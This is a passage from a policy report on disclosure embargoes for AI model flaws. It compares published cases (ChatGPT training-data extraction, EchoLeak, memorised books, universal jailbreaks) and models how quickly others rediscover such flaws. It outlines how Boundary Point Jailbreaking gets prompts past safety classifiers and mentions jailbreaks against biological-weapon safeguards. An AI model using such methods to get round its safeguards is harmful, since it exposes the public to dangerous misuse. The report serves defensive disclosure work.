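A release can also come late, as Anthropic's postponed training run shows, or not at all. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. Anyone who had agreed to wait for that model before disclosing a flaw would have had no disclosure date.

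Old models also stay in use after new ones appear. OpenAI's biological bounty paid for jailbreaks in both GPT-5.5 and the newer GPT-5.6 until 27 July 2026, and only in GPT-5.6 after that. That change ended the reward for finding flaws in GPT-5.5 but did not by itself withdraw the model. When Anthropic investigated the report about Fable 5 in June, it could still test GPT-5.4, although OpenAI had opened its bounty for GPT-5.5 in April.

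A vendor may even use an older model as part of a newer model's safeguards. Requests that Fable 5's classifier blocks go to Opus 4.8, so retraining Fable 5 doesn't change those answers. If Opus 4.8 has the same flaw, the vendor would have to retire it or protect it with an updated classifier before publication.

Finally, the new model may still have the flaw, particularly if the flaw is a weakness to a method of attack and not just to one prompt. One example is Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the technique that UK AISI published in February 2026. Attackers usually learn little from a refused request, because a refusal doesn't show how close the request came to getting through. CNAS explains how the technique gets around this. The attacker starts with harmful prompts that the model refuses, then distorts the text at random until some get through. The share that gets through serves as a score,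 which the attacker tries to raise by changing a piece of text placed in front of every prompt. The attacker then gradually removes the distortion while improving that text, until it gets the undistorted prompts past the safeguards.

A vendor can train a new model to refuse the text that one such attack produced. The attacker can then run the same procedure on the new model and get different text. Waiting for the release would protect users from the old prompt but not from the method. Before agreeing to wait, the researcher in the opening case would need to know whether she had found a single prompt or a method for producing them.

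Most of these problems go away if she and the vendor agree on a test that the release must pass and set a backstop date. In the table, the retrained model is due on day 150, and the backstop is the 180-day cap from the earlier example.

| What happens | Publication at the next release | Publication when a release passes the test, or on day 180 if sooner |
|---|---|---|
| The retrained model arrives on time and passes | Day 150 | Day 150 |
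| The vendor first releases another model, trained before the report, on day 20 | Day 20 | Day 150 |
| The retrained model is 60 days late | Day 210 | Day 180 |
| The vendor shelves the retrained model | No date | Day 180 |
| The retrained model arrives on time but fails | Day 150 | Day 180 |

With both conditions, the release can only bring publication forward. The arrangement is a 180-day deadline that moves up if the vendor succeeds, so the finder might as well call it that when she proposes it. A vendor may not see early publication as much of a reward, but it should still prefer the details to come out alongside evidence that the repair works, and the finder can offer to publish her test results with them.

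She might also allow a few weeks after the release, because companies that build products on a vendor's model need time to move to the new version and check that their software still works with it. A hosted model is more like ordinary software for these companies than for someone using a chatbot.

### One flaw, several vendors

A date that suits one vendor may be much too early for another. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple public techniques. If the same jailbreak works on models from four companies, publishing the method discloses it for all four at once, even though each company has its own classifier, training schedule and view of how urgent the flaw is.

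Suppose vendor A blocks the jailbreak on day 7 and vendor B on day 40. Vendor C has to fine-tune its model and finishes on day 100. Vendor D has published its weights and can't repair the copies people have downloaded.

| Rule for the shared date | Publication | Vendors whose models still have the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| When the first vendor is ready | Day 7 | B, C and D |
| CERT/CC's 45 days, by analogy | Day 45 | C and D |
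| 90 days, by analogy | Day 90 | C and D |
| When the last vendor is ready | Never | D |

Waiting for everyone gets harder with each vendor that joins. If every vendor has the same chance of finishing within the deadline, and their chances are independent, then:

chance that all finish in time = (chance that one finishes in time)^(number of vendors)

If five AI vendors each had an independent 85% chance of repairing a shared jailbreak within ninety days, matching Google's 2015 figure for software bugs, all five would be ready by day 90 only about 44% of the time. This calculation illustrates how each added vendor lowers the chance that all are ready, and isn't a forecast. Vendors that share examples for training their classifiers would tend to finish together, which would improve the odds.

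It isn't always clear which vendors have the flaw, because one company may allow an answer that another treats as a flaw. The weaker models that matched Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests included Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and they may not have needed a jailbreak. A company that allows the answer would see nothing to repair and no reason to keep quiet about it.

Outsiders also struggle to tell whether two companies are repairing the same flaw. Software vendors use CVE numbers, public identifiers for individual vulnerabilities, partly to make this clear, but OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its process for assigning them.

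The vendors' terms make coordination even harder. Anthropic encourages researchers to report a shared vulnerability separately to each affected company, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the NDAs in the private programmes leave it unclear whether participants may do so with a jailbreak. Anthropic's public bounty forbids telling a third party about a vulnerability without the company's written confirmation. It makes an exception for reporting similar vulnerabilities in other organisations' services, but a coordinator such as CERT/CC has no affected service. Read literally, the rule would require a researcher to get Anthropic's permission before asking a coordinator for help with a flaw that the bounty covers.

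### One report to many recipients

FLARE-AI, the shared reporting form, takes over notifying everyone. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Eight systems coordinated with other organisations, nine allowed public disclosure and only three let reporters stay anonymous. Many researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels.

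A reporter using FLARE-AI first answers questions that classify the problem. The form then shows the fields relevant to that kind of flaw. Six fields are always required. The form produces a report that both people and software can read. The reporter can download it and send it herself, or have FLARE-AI send it to several developers, coordinators and incident databases at once. The form was developed with staff from CERT/CC, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

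All the vendors can then learn of the flaw on the same day, which gives a shared embargo a clear start, but FLARE-AI does not set an end date. Longpre and colleagues list no public disclosure process for FLARE-AI, their own system, when they compare reporting systems. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that it can send reports directly into CERT/CC's coordination process. If CERT/CC takes the case, its 45-day deadline could apply, which the vendors might not expect.

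### A clearinghouse with a limited embargo

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would also set the disclosure date. It would take reports about released models year-round and verify who submitted them. Its staff would grade each jailbreak against criteria drawn up with the AI companies, and call in specialists to judge whether the model's answers were dangerous. They would then notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo that allowed reasonable time for repairs.

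During the embargo, the clearinghouse could host shared data so that one company's examples help train another's classifier, which would help most with the slower vendors in a shared case. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, already has an agreement under which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other members exchange such information. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the companies to use this agreement heavily and to publish how much they use it.

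When the embargo ended, the clearinghouse would help the finder publish with credit and pay them a bounty funded by the companies. It would also publish how often people find jailbreaks in each model, how severe they are and how long the company takes to fix them. Those repair times would help set later embargoes, but the clearinghouse would need to define carefully when a jailbreak counts as fixed. Otherwise, one company could report a fix on the day its classifier blocked a single prompt, while another waited until its model resisted a whole family of similar prompts, and the more careful company would look slower.

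The proposal doesn't specify a number of days. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe earlier practice in software as an embargo of a few months, which suggests roughly the length they have in mind. A coordinator would probably want to choose a period for each case anyway, but the finder should be able to learn the maximum before she hands over her report, so that she doesn't still face an open-ended wait.

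### A government process

CNAS proposes that two US agencies, CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA), coordinate disclosure. They would meet model providers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders had the advantage. Through a standing process, they would collect reports of new jailbreaks, reproduce each attack and its variants, test them on models across the industry, assess the risk and share the results within the government. They would then authorise public disclosure in a way that limited the danger.

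Testing across the industry would be valuable in itself because it would show which vendors have the flaw before anyone argues about a disclosure date. CNAS's severity assessment also separates four factors that a single rating tends to mix up: how many kinds of request the jailbreak works for, whether it keeps working in long conversations and agentic work, how dangerous the resulting answers are, and how many people could obtain or reproduce the method. The agencies could use the last factor to shorten an embargo when the technique is already spreading.

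CNAS sets no time limit, so the finder would depend on the government's consent as she now depends on the vendor's. The agencies have no product to protect, which is an improvement. But the NSA also gathers foreign intelligence, and some researchers will suspect it of wanting to keep useful flaws for itself. Anthropic's description of its safeguards for Fable 5 quotes the US government's position that in most cases "responsibly disclosing a newly discovered vulnerability is clearly in the national interest". That position concerns software, and the government could easily treat a jailbreak for biological weapons as an exception. A US agency might also hesitate to send a working jailbreak to a foreign company such as Moonshot AI, even though publication would expose Moonshot's users along with everyone else's.

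Laws that require companies to report to an authority need not break an embargo. Longpre and colleagues give the example of Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, which concerns serious incidents. They define an incident as an event that has already caused actual harm, loss or a policy violation. A flaw that one researcher has found and reported privately usually hasn't done that. If attackers start using it during the embargo, the vendor may have to inform an authority, but a confidential report to a regulator doesn't make the prompt public. An embargo agreement should say that either side may make reports the law requires. Barton-Cooper and Gleave likewise want NDAs to let researchers notify governments.

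### What a coordinator can make a vendor do

A coordinator outside government can ask a vendor for a repair but can't order one. CERT/CC's main leverage is that it will publish the flaw. This works fairly well for software, where a published vulnerability is unwelcome but survivable. It works least well for the flaws that most need a quick repair. If a jailbreak helps someone make a biological weapon, no responsible coordinator would publish the prompt after 45 days because the company was slow, and the company knows that.

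A clearinghouse could make a more believable threat by publishing information that embarrasses the company without helping attackers. For example, it could announce that a particular model has had an unrepaired critical jailbreak for 120 days. Customers choosing between models would care about that, as would insurers and regulators. The clearinghouse would have to be willing to criticise the companies that pay for its bounties, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't explain how it would stay independent of them. Companies could also decline to join, as they can with FLARE-AI. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say FLARE-AI's success depends on labs choosing to engage.

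The US government has power over vendors, as the suspension of Fable 5 showed, but switching off a model for all its users is far too drastic a way to enforce a repair date for an ordinary jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that a clearinghouse's records could give regulators a basis for mandatory repair times. A vendor that missed the deadline could face a penalty while the jailbreak prompt stayed private. Regulators would first have to decide whether a classifier update counts as a repair.

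## How long embargoes on model flaws have lasted in practice

A regulator choosing a mandatory repair time for AI models would have few past cases to learn from. In the public cases, finders waited from zero to more than nine months before publishing. Most of the dates come from the finders' own papers, and vendors seldom confirm them.

### Two early cases

In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues got ChatGPT to reproduce more than ten thousand passages from its training data, some containing people's contact details. They write in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) that they told OpenAI on 30 August and allowed 90 days, following standard disclosure timelines. Those timelines come from software, and the team applied them to a model by analogy. They published on 28 November, when the 90 days ended.

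Counting the embargo from the report leaves out the seven weeks before it. According to the team's post *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, one member noticed the odd behaviour on 11 July, and the group understood it on 31 July. In early August several other researchers came across the same behaviour without realising that the model was repeating its training data. At least one of them posted about it, so the flaw was partly public before the embargo began.

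OpenAI had blocked the reported prompt by the time the paper came out. 404 Media's *Google Researchers’ Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data* describes a failed attempt to repeat the attack on ChatGPT. But The Decoder's *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data* reports that the attack still worked on a version of the model in Microsoft's Azure cloud.

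The researchers who found the flaw didn't consider the block a real repair, because it stopped one exploit but the model had still memorised much of its training data. They wrote that this underlying weakness was far harder to remove. They seem to have been right, because in 2025 other researchers got a newer model to reproduce entire books.

The second case needed no change to any model. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered one layer of the secret weights of OpenAI models and found that Google's PaLM-2 was vulnerable too. The team notified vendors in December 2023, according to its post of the same title (2024). Google changed its API (the interface through which other programs use a model) after the 90-day period, and OpenAI did so on 3 March 2024. The team published later that month.

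Both companies restricted a combination of API settings, which made the attack more expensive but not impossible. Anthropic had never offered one of the settings, so its models were not vulnerable. Restoring the settings would presumably bring the flaw back. Both companies made the change at about the deadline, much as many software vendors did under Project Zero's rules, but two vendors are too few to show a pattern.

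### Five months for an application

Repairs to the application around a model can take much longer than the single business day OpenAI needed for ChatGPT Agent. In January 2025, the company Aim Security found EchoLeak, a flaw that let outsiders steal confidential information through Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads a company's email and files. According to *EchoLeak*, a case study by two outside researchers (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Microsoft made its first repairs in April and completed the full repair, on its own servers, in May. Aim published its findings on 11 June, between 131 and 161 days after reporting the flaw.

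A fixed 90-day deadline would have expired by 1 May at the latest, probably before Microsoft had finished the repair. Aim instead came forward only once Microsoft had dealt with the flaw, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). The Decoder's *Microsoft struggled with critical Copilot vulnerability for months* reports that the full repair took five months. Microsoft, the only source on this point, said it had no evidence of attacks using the flaw, so the extra weeks seem to have done no harm.

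An earlier flaw in the same product took about as long to repair. *Trust No AI* (2024) dates the flaw's discovery to February 2024 and Microsoft's repair to July. A finder therefore can't assume that a repair will be quick just because it belongs in the application.

An embargo is harder to time when a flaw affects many vendors. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes a side channel, which leaks information indirectly even when nobody can read the messages themselves. The researchers notified 28 providers in June 2025, with help from Microsoft's security response centre. OpenAI and xAI repaired their services in August, Mistral AI in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined to act, and several had still not answered when the researchers published in November. Five months was enough for all four vendors that the paper names, but no embargo of any length would have led to repairs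 by the providers that declined.

### Publishing before the classifier is ready

UK AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, its automated attack on classifiers, on 17 February 2026. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues had tested it in November 2025 on Anthropic's and OpenAI's defences against biological misuse (*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, 2026). They told both companies about the attack at least six weeks before publication. Mitigation was under way by then, but the paper doesn't report that either company had finished.

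Publishing at that stage was less risky than it sounds because the paper leaves out some technical details, the attack had taken months to develop, and the testers' accounts were exempt from the bans an ordinary attacker would risk. Waiting for better classifiers might not have helped much, because Davies and colleagues think vendors also need to look for suspicious patterns across many requests.

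The classifier update for Fable 5 has clearer dates, but a government order drew public attention to that bypass, so the timing is weak evidence of how long someone who finds a flaw would normally wait before disclosing it.

### Flaws in the weights

The closest case to an embargo for retraining involves books that models had memorised. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) got Claude 3.7 Sonnet to return about 96% of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word, while GPT-4.1 returned 4%. The text is stored in the weights, so filters can block it from the output, but only retraining or withdrawing the model would remove it.

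On 9 September 2025 the team told Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI that it would wait 90 days before publishing. It cited Project Zero's 2021 policy, which covers software, so it was again applying a software policy to AI models by analogy. All but xAI acknowledged the message. On 9 December the team found that its procedure still worked on some of the systems, and it published in January 2026. Its disclosure statement mentions no request for more time.

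Anthropic had stopped offering Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat interface by 29 November. That ended the problem for people using the model there, but Ahmed and colleagues don't attribute the removal to their report, and companies routinely retire old models.

Keeping to the deadline was fairly easy to justify here. Publication could help people copy books, but it also gave courts evidence they had lacked. Ahmed and colleagues note that the plaintiffs in two US copyright cases had brought no compelling evidence that the models could reproduce their works.

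None of these published accounts describes an embargo that a finder and a vendor extended to allow for retraining. Such agreements may exist but be confidential or too minor to have drawn notice. Still, a vendor that wants five months to retrain has no well-known precedent to cite, and the finder has no example to follow when setting conditions for the extension.

One comparison of successive models also suggests that a new release does not always bring a repair. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a FAR.AI report, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested combinations of common jailbreak techniques on several companies' models. Expert-designed attacks on xAI's Grok 4.3 included ten universal jailbreaks for biology, none of which worked on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas tested, including chemical weapons and cyberattacks, the newer model had at least as many universal jailbreaks as the older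 one. Nothing suggests that xAI had retrained Grok 4.5 against these attacks, so the comparison is better evidence about ordinary releases than about targeted retraining.

### Reports with no agreed embargo

Some finders never get to discuss a publication date with the developer. Barton-Cooper says his October 2025 report to xAI drew only an automated reply. He and Gleave made the report public on 3 August 2026, at least nine months later, but left out the jailbreak prompt. xAI's account isn't public, and neither is whether the jailbreak still works.

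*Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* appeared in September 2026, about five months after the first report to Anthropic. The team wrote to Anthropic in April and again on 20 May, got no meaningful feedback, and tried individual researchers whose addresses they found on Anthropic's papers. They also contacted OpenAI's support staff on 20 May, who thanked them and passed the findings on. The paper's disclosure statement records no repair by either company.

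*Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026) was published in a similar way. Its authors informed OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic on 21 January 2026, and disclosure was still in progress when they submitted the paper, which appeared in June. Both papers state that they are submissions, so the academic calendar may have influenced their publication dates more than any repair did.

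*ADVERSA* (2026) gave Anthropic, Google and OpenAI no notice, on the grounds that the jailbreaks used general strategies that other papers had already described. That is a fair reason not to impose an embargo, though the vendors could still have used the examples.

An embargo can also end by accident. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) studies models that recommend nonexistent software packages. Attackers could publish malicious software under the invented names, so the researchers meant to withhold the list of names. They disclosed the problem on 29 April 2026 and accidentally put the full list in a public repository the next day. They noticed on 23 July but didn't fully remove it from their own repository until 7 November, and someone else's copy is still online. A longer embargo leaves more time for such mistakes, though this one happened too early for a shorter embargo to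 have prevented it.

### The dates side by side

| Flaw | Reported | Repaired | Published | Type of repair | Who chose the date | Still worked at publication? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's training data | 30 Aug 2023 | By publication | 28 Nov 2023 | Block on the reported prompt | Finders, 90 days | Not in ChatGPT; reportedly yes through Azure |
| Part of a production model | Dec 2023 | Google after 90 days; OpenAI 3 Mar 2024 | Mar 2024 | API change | Finders, 90 days | Yes, at higher cost |
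| Microsoft 365 Copilot, earlier flaw | Found Feb 2024 | July 2024 | By Dec 2024 | Application | Not stated | No |
| EchoLeak | Jan 2025 | Partly in Apr, fully in May 2025 | 11 June 2025 | Application | Aim, after the repair | No |
| Whisper Leak | June 2025 | Aug to Oct 2025 at four named vendors | Nov 2025 | Vendors' defences, type not stated | Finders | Presumably, where vendors had declined to act |
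| Memorised books | 9 Sept 2025 | No repair reported | Jan 2026 | None reported | Finders, 90 days | Yes, on some systems |
| Barton-Cooper's jailbreak (xAI) | Oct 2025 | Unknown | 3 Aug 2026, without the prompt | Unknown | Finder | Unknown |
| Boundary Point Jailbreaking | By early Jan 2026 | Under way at publication | 17 Feb 2026 | Classifier defences and monitoring | Not stated | No complete repair reported |
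| Jailbreaks against multiple defences | 21 Jan 2026 | No repair reported | June 2026 | None reported | Finders | Not stated |
| ADVERSA | Not reported | No repair reported | Mar 2026 | None reported | Finder | Not stated |
| Invented package names | 29 Apr 2026 | No repair reported | 30 Apr 2026 | None reported | Nobody (accident) | Not stated |
| Cipher jailbreaks | Apr and 20 May 2026 | No repair reported | Sept 2026 | None reported | Finders | Not stated |
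| FAR.AI's tests | Before release | No repair reported | Aug 2026 | None reported | FAR.AI | Not stated |

None of these cases has an agreed publication date that both sides have publicly confirmed. Ahmed and colleagues told the vendors about their 90-day period, and three vendors acknowledged the message, but that doesn't mean they consented to the date. Aim may have promised Microsoft that it would wait for the repair, or may have decided to wait on its own. The only explicit agreement was a disclosure agreement about what the finders would publish, under which Carlini and colleagues kept the sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models secret. They had obtained OpenAI's approval before extracting anything from its models.

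The most common embargo is ninety days, but A. Feder Cooper co-wrote all three papers that use it, so it may be the habit of one group of researchers more than a standard for the whole field.

Deeper repairs also haven't had longer embargoes. Microsoft got about five months to change an application, while the vendors whose models had memorised books got 90 days and a few weeks. The difference probably has more to do with how much harm early publication could do and whether the finder could see that a repair was coming. Publishing EchoLeak early would have exposed companies' confidential files while Microsoft was still working on the repair.

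### What finders held back

Several finders published their results without everything needed to reproduce them. FAR.AI gave companies its full report in advance, then published a redacted version. Governments, safety institutes, developers and established security researchers can ask for the rest. Timm and colleagues don't say how much notice the companies had, but the results date from the week of 13 July 2026 and the report came out in August, so the companies probably had seven weeks at most.

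*ADVERSA* names the general strategies that worked but withholds the exact prompts. Withholding the prompts may protect less than it appears to, because Timm and colleagues expect widely shared prompts to stop working once vendors patch them, whereas the idea behind a prompt can be reused in a new one. The strategies *ADVERSA* names were already public, so naming them again revealed little.

*Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* releases prompt templates and a database of attack features so that other researchers can check the work and defenders can study it. The release came before disclosure to four vendors was finished, which is hard to reconcile with the reasons for an embargo.

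### What is missing from the record

These cases can't show how long a typical embargo lasts. Most come from academic papers, and academics usually want to publish. A vendor that repairs a flaw quietly has no reason to announce when it learned of the problem, and confidentiality agreements in the private bounty programmes hide other cases.

Government testers' work is mostly missing too. Davies says that his team at UK AISI found and reported a number of attacks to OpenAI and Anthropic and helped fix them, but he gives no dates. CyberScoop reports that one of those jailbreaks was so severe that Anthropic rebuilt its whole safeguard architecture instead of trying to patch it. That sounds like months of work, and the case might be the best available evidence on slow repairs, but it can't help anyone set a deadline without the dates of the report and the repair.

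The record is also biased towards short waits, because a case usually enters it only when somebody publishes. An embargo that began in 2025 and is still running wouldn't appear, so the record would miss cases where the finder agreed to wait for a retrained model and is still waiting.

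## What the choice depends on: rediscovery, vendor speed and who can act

The published cases record how long finders waited to disclose a flaw, but not whether that was too long. The answer depends on how soon an attacker finds the same flaw, whether a deadline makes the vendor finish the repair sooner, and what anyone else could do with the details. Nearly all measurements of these factors come from conventional software, so they apply to model flaws only by analogy.

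### How soon others find the same flaw

Keeping a flaw secret protects users only while attackers don't know about it. A participant in Stanley's mailing-list discussion pointed out that someone else who finds the flaw may send the vendor a duplicate report, but if they are hostile, they will exploit it while the first finder is still keeping it secret.

The lowest estimates of rediscovery come from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study by RAND, a US research organisation. The study used a private collection of more than 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016, all for vulnerabilities that had no public patch when the collection's owners found them. After a year, outsiders had found and disclosed about 5.7% of a given stock of vulnerabilities. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* puts the risk for the first ninety days at under 1%. At those rates, outsiders would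 rarely rediscover a vulnerability even during a 180-day embargo.

The 5.7% looks low beside another estimate in the same study, where Ablon and Bogart put the share of exploits that stay secret for no more than a year and a half at about a quarter. At a constant rate, about 17% would stop being secret each year. The two figures come from separate analyses of the data, and a cautious finder would plan on the higher one. She also couldn't tell from the bug itself how long it was likely to stay secret, because Ablon and Bogart found no characteristic that predicted this.

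Jason Healey of Columbia University raised a more basic objection. He told The Intercept (2017) that RAND counted a rediscovery only when somebody made the vulnerability public, but that the worry is about governments and criminals who find one and keep it secret.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found higher rediscovery rates using duplicate reports. It counted how many of 2,679 vulnerabilities, nearly all of high or critical severity, had been reported to the vendor by at least two independent parties.

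| Software | Vulnerabilities | Reported again | Share | Share within a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome (browser) | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% | 6.9% |
| Android (phones) | 352 | 77 | 21.9% | 13.9% |
| Firefox (browser) | 472 | 66 | 14.0% | Not given |
| OpenSSL (encryption library) | 57 | 2 | 3.5% | Not given |
| All | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% | Not given |

These figures are closer to what happens during an embargo, since they cover the time between the first report and the patch. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the repeat reports came in the first month. This doesn't mean a secret is safe after a month. People have little reason to report a bug after the patch is out, so a quick repair lowers the count of repeat reports. Incomplete records lower it too. Two teams found Heartbleed, an OpenSSL vulnerability, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credit only one.

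Herr and colleagues also report that researchers on Bugcrowd, a bug bounty platform, rediscovered 16.9% of bugs in the most severe tier, compared with 28.1% and 25.8% in the next two. The lower rate for the most severe bugs is unexpected, and it is some evidence against Project Zero's view that severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find a bug. However, bounty hunters may report whatever is easiest to find, which an intelligence agency would not do.

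All of this predates the language models that, according to Project Zero and Anthropic, have made rediscovery more common. The published support for that claim is mostly anecdotal. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes how Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, reported a bug in April 2026 that let people check out of an online shop without paying. He learned that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. Soon afterwards another researcher agreed a five-day embargo with Linux distributors over a vulnerability called Dirty Frag, but other people who had independently found the same class of bug published it within hours, before any distributor had a patch.

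Both stories are alarming, but Anand chose them to support an argument, and nobody has said how many embargoes held that spring. Dirty Frag also came a week after Copy Fail, another serious Linux vulnerability, was published, and that may have prompted people to look in the same places. Attackers are automating the search. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Google's threat analysts reported in November finding an exposed server that ran an attacker's framework for researching vulnerabilities and turning them into weapons.

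According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), its count of reported bugs fell between October and November 2026 because many turned out to duplicate its other findings. If Claude keeps finding the same bugs, somebody else running Claude may find them too. But these duplicates all came from one company's programme, and Anthropic doesn't say how many there were, so they don't show how often separate groups find the same bug.

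### Rediscovering a jailbreak

Some of the evidence on how quickly people rediscover model flaws is indirect. Several people stumbled on the behaviour behind the 2023 attack on ChatGPT's training data within about a month of the first finder. UK AISI's testers have found universal jailbreaks within hours, but that is the time to find some jailbreak, not a particular one already reported.

The difference matters because an attacker can use one jailbreak in place of another, and FAR.AI found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in some leading models. Suppose a model has a hundred jailbreaks that are equally easy to find, and a researcher finds one. An attacker who also finds one has only a 1% chance of finding the same one, so its rediscovery rate is tiny. But the attacker can use any of the other 99 instead, so keeping the researcher's jailbreak secret or repairing only that one protects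 almost nobody.

A well-defended model, by contrast, may have few serious jailbreaks. Red-teamers found only one high-risk flaw in Anthropic's production classifier of January 2026. A jailbreak that scarce is worth keeping secret, because an attacker who doesn't have it may not find another. A finder should therefore ask how much work it would take to find a substitute, as well as how soon someone else will find the same prompt.

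AI vendors could measure rediscovery better than software companies can. A hosted model runs on the vendor's servers, so after a report the vendor could search any conversations it has kept for the same technique. That would find hostile users, whom a count of duplicate reports misses. Privacy rules and storage limits would leave gaps in the records, and the search might miss reworded prompts.

Bounty records would also help measure how quickly people rediscover flaws. Under its HackerOne rules, Anthropic pays only for the first of several duplicate reports, so its staff already have to decide which reports describe the same bug. That programme excludes jailbreaks, but the company could group the jailbreak reports it receives by email in the same way. It could then publish the number of days between the first and second reports of each technique, without revealing the technique.

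A vendor could also have two teams attack the same model without talking to each other. Suppose the first finds 20 jailbreaks, the second finds 15, and three are the same. The second team has rediscovered 15% of the first team's jailbreaks, and a standard method for estimating animal populations gives the total:

estimated number of jailbreaks = (first team's finds × second team's finds) ÷ finds in common = (20 × 15) ÷ 3 = 100

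Some jailbreaks are surely much easier to find than others, so the estimate will be too low. Both teams would also need to agree in advance whether "the same" means the same prompt or the same method. Still, finders would learn more about jailbreaks from a few exercises like this than from any of the software studies.

### Whether deadlines speed up repair

Deadlines are meant to make vendors repair flaws sooner. A vendor pays for the repair, while its users suffer much of the harm from a delay, so it will tend to repair later than they would like. Publication brings the vendor bad press and angry customers, so a believable deadline gives it a reason to finish the repair first. This theory assumes that the vendor can finish sooner by trying harder.

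Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, tested how publishing a flaw affects patch times, using data from CERT/CC and the security site SecurityFocus. They found that disclosure made a vendor that hadn't yet released a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment. If that chance were otherwise constant, disclosure would cut an average remaining wait of 100 days to about 40.

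This study is the best evidence that publication makes vendors respond faster, and a second dataset gave consistent results. But the disclosure dates were not random, so part of the difference may come from which vulnerabilities people chose to publish. The study also measures how vendors respond once a vulnerability is public, not how they respond to a deadline before publication. It found that vendors responded more slowly when someone other than CERT/CC disclosed the vulnerability, so a post by a lone jailbreaker might have less effect than a notice from a coordinator.

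A later study of 473 exploited vulnerabilities seems to contradict this. Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute found that publishing exploit code before a patch gave criminals a head start and didn't make companies fix the problem more urgently, according to Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*. However, the companies studied seem to be users of the software, who can't install a patch before the vendor releases it. The study also covers only exploited vulnerabilities, so it leaves out any that vendors repaired in time. It gives good reason to withhold working exploit code, but less reason to oppose deadlines.

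Vendors repaired about 97% of the bugs in Project Zero's 2025 count before publication, under its deadline and grace period, but it is unknown what they would have done without a deadline. The team is shortening the deadline in stages, which will soon allow a better test. If vendors start finishing just before day 60 in 2027 and just before day 30 in 2028, the deadline is probably the cause. AI tools will also be speeding up repairs in those years, so the test needs a comparison with vendors reporting to a programme that keeps its deadline unchanged.

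Anthropic's dashboard of 2 November 2026 shows much worse results. Open-source maintainers had acknowledged 71% of the reported vulnerabilities, but Anthropic knew of patches for only 12%, even though its policy at the time set a ninety-day deadline.

Some of those reports were only days old, and Anthropic calls patches a lagging indicator, "since patches take a long time to create". Two weeks later it justified a shorter deadline partly by saying that repairs no longer move at human speed. Both statements may be true, since a model can write a patch in minutes but a volunteer may not check it for weeks. Anthropic could test this by publishing the share of reported bugs patched within 30, 60 and 90 days, counting only reports at least that old. Its public ledger contains patch dates but lists a bug's project only after the disclosure window closes, so outsiders can't yet calculate these shares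 for everything Anthropic has reported.

The dashboard also shows a delay between confirming a flaw and reporting it, which no deadline covers. Outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 of Claude's findings as real, but Anthropic counts only 1,862 reports to maintainers through that route. Some of the rest are duplicates, and others are waiting because Anthropic and the firms lack the capacity to report them. An attacker can also find a bug during that wait, so a finder worried about rediscovery should count the time from the day she found the flaw.

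### What pressure can do to a training run

A vendor that has to retrain a model has less room to hurry than maintainers who are short of time and can put one repair ahead of another. Suppose the vendor needs 150 days, with 60 spent waiting for the next scheduled run, 60 preparing data and training, and 30 testing and releasing the model. Managers facing a deadline might start sooner, which would remove most of the wait. Extra processors and staff could shorten the data preparation and training somewhat. Users should least want the vendor to rush the testing, since a hurried release could bring new flaws.

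In this example, the vendor could perhaps finish by day 90, but only if it had computers free and no stronger reason to wait. It might also fine-tune the current model instead of waiting for the new training run. That could be a deadline's most useful effect, provided the fine-tuned model passes the same test as the retrained one would.

Vendors could settle much of this by giving four dates for each repaired flaw: when the report arrived, when work on the training data began, when training began, and when users got the repaired model. If most of that time was spent waiting, a finder would have good reason to refuse a long extension. A ninety-day deadline would only mean publishing the flaw before the repair if most of the time went to training and testing.

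### An illustrative calculation

A rough calculation can show how rediscovery and vendor speed work together. Call a day exposed if at least one attacker knows of the flaw and the vendor has not yet repaired it. Suppose attackers have a constant daily rate r of finding the flaw for themselves. If the finder keeps quiet, the expected number of exposed days by day T is:

expected exposed days = T − (1 − e^(−rT)) ÷ r

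A 5% chance of hostile rediscovery every 30 days gives an r of about 0.0017. In the table, the vendor needs 180 days to repair the flaw, and the finder either stays silent until then or publishes on day 90. The last column gives the latest repair date at which publishing on day 90 would cause no more exposure than silence.

| Chance of hostile rediscovery per 30 days | Exposed days if silent until day 180 | Exposed days if published on day 90, repair still on day 180 | Repair date needed to break even |
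|---|---|---|---|
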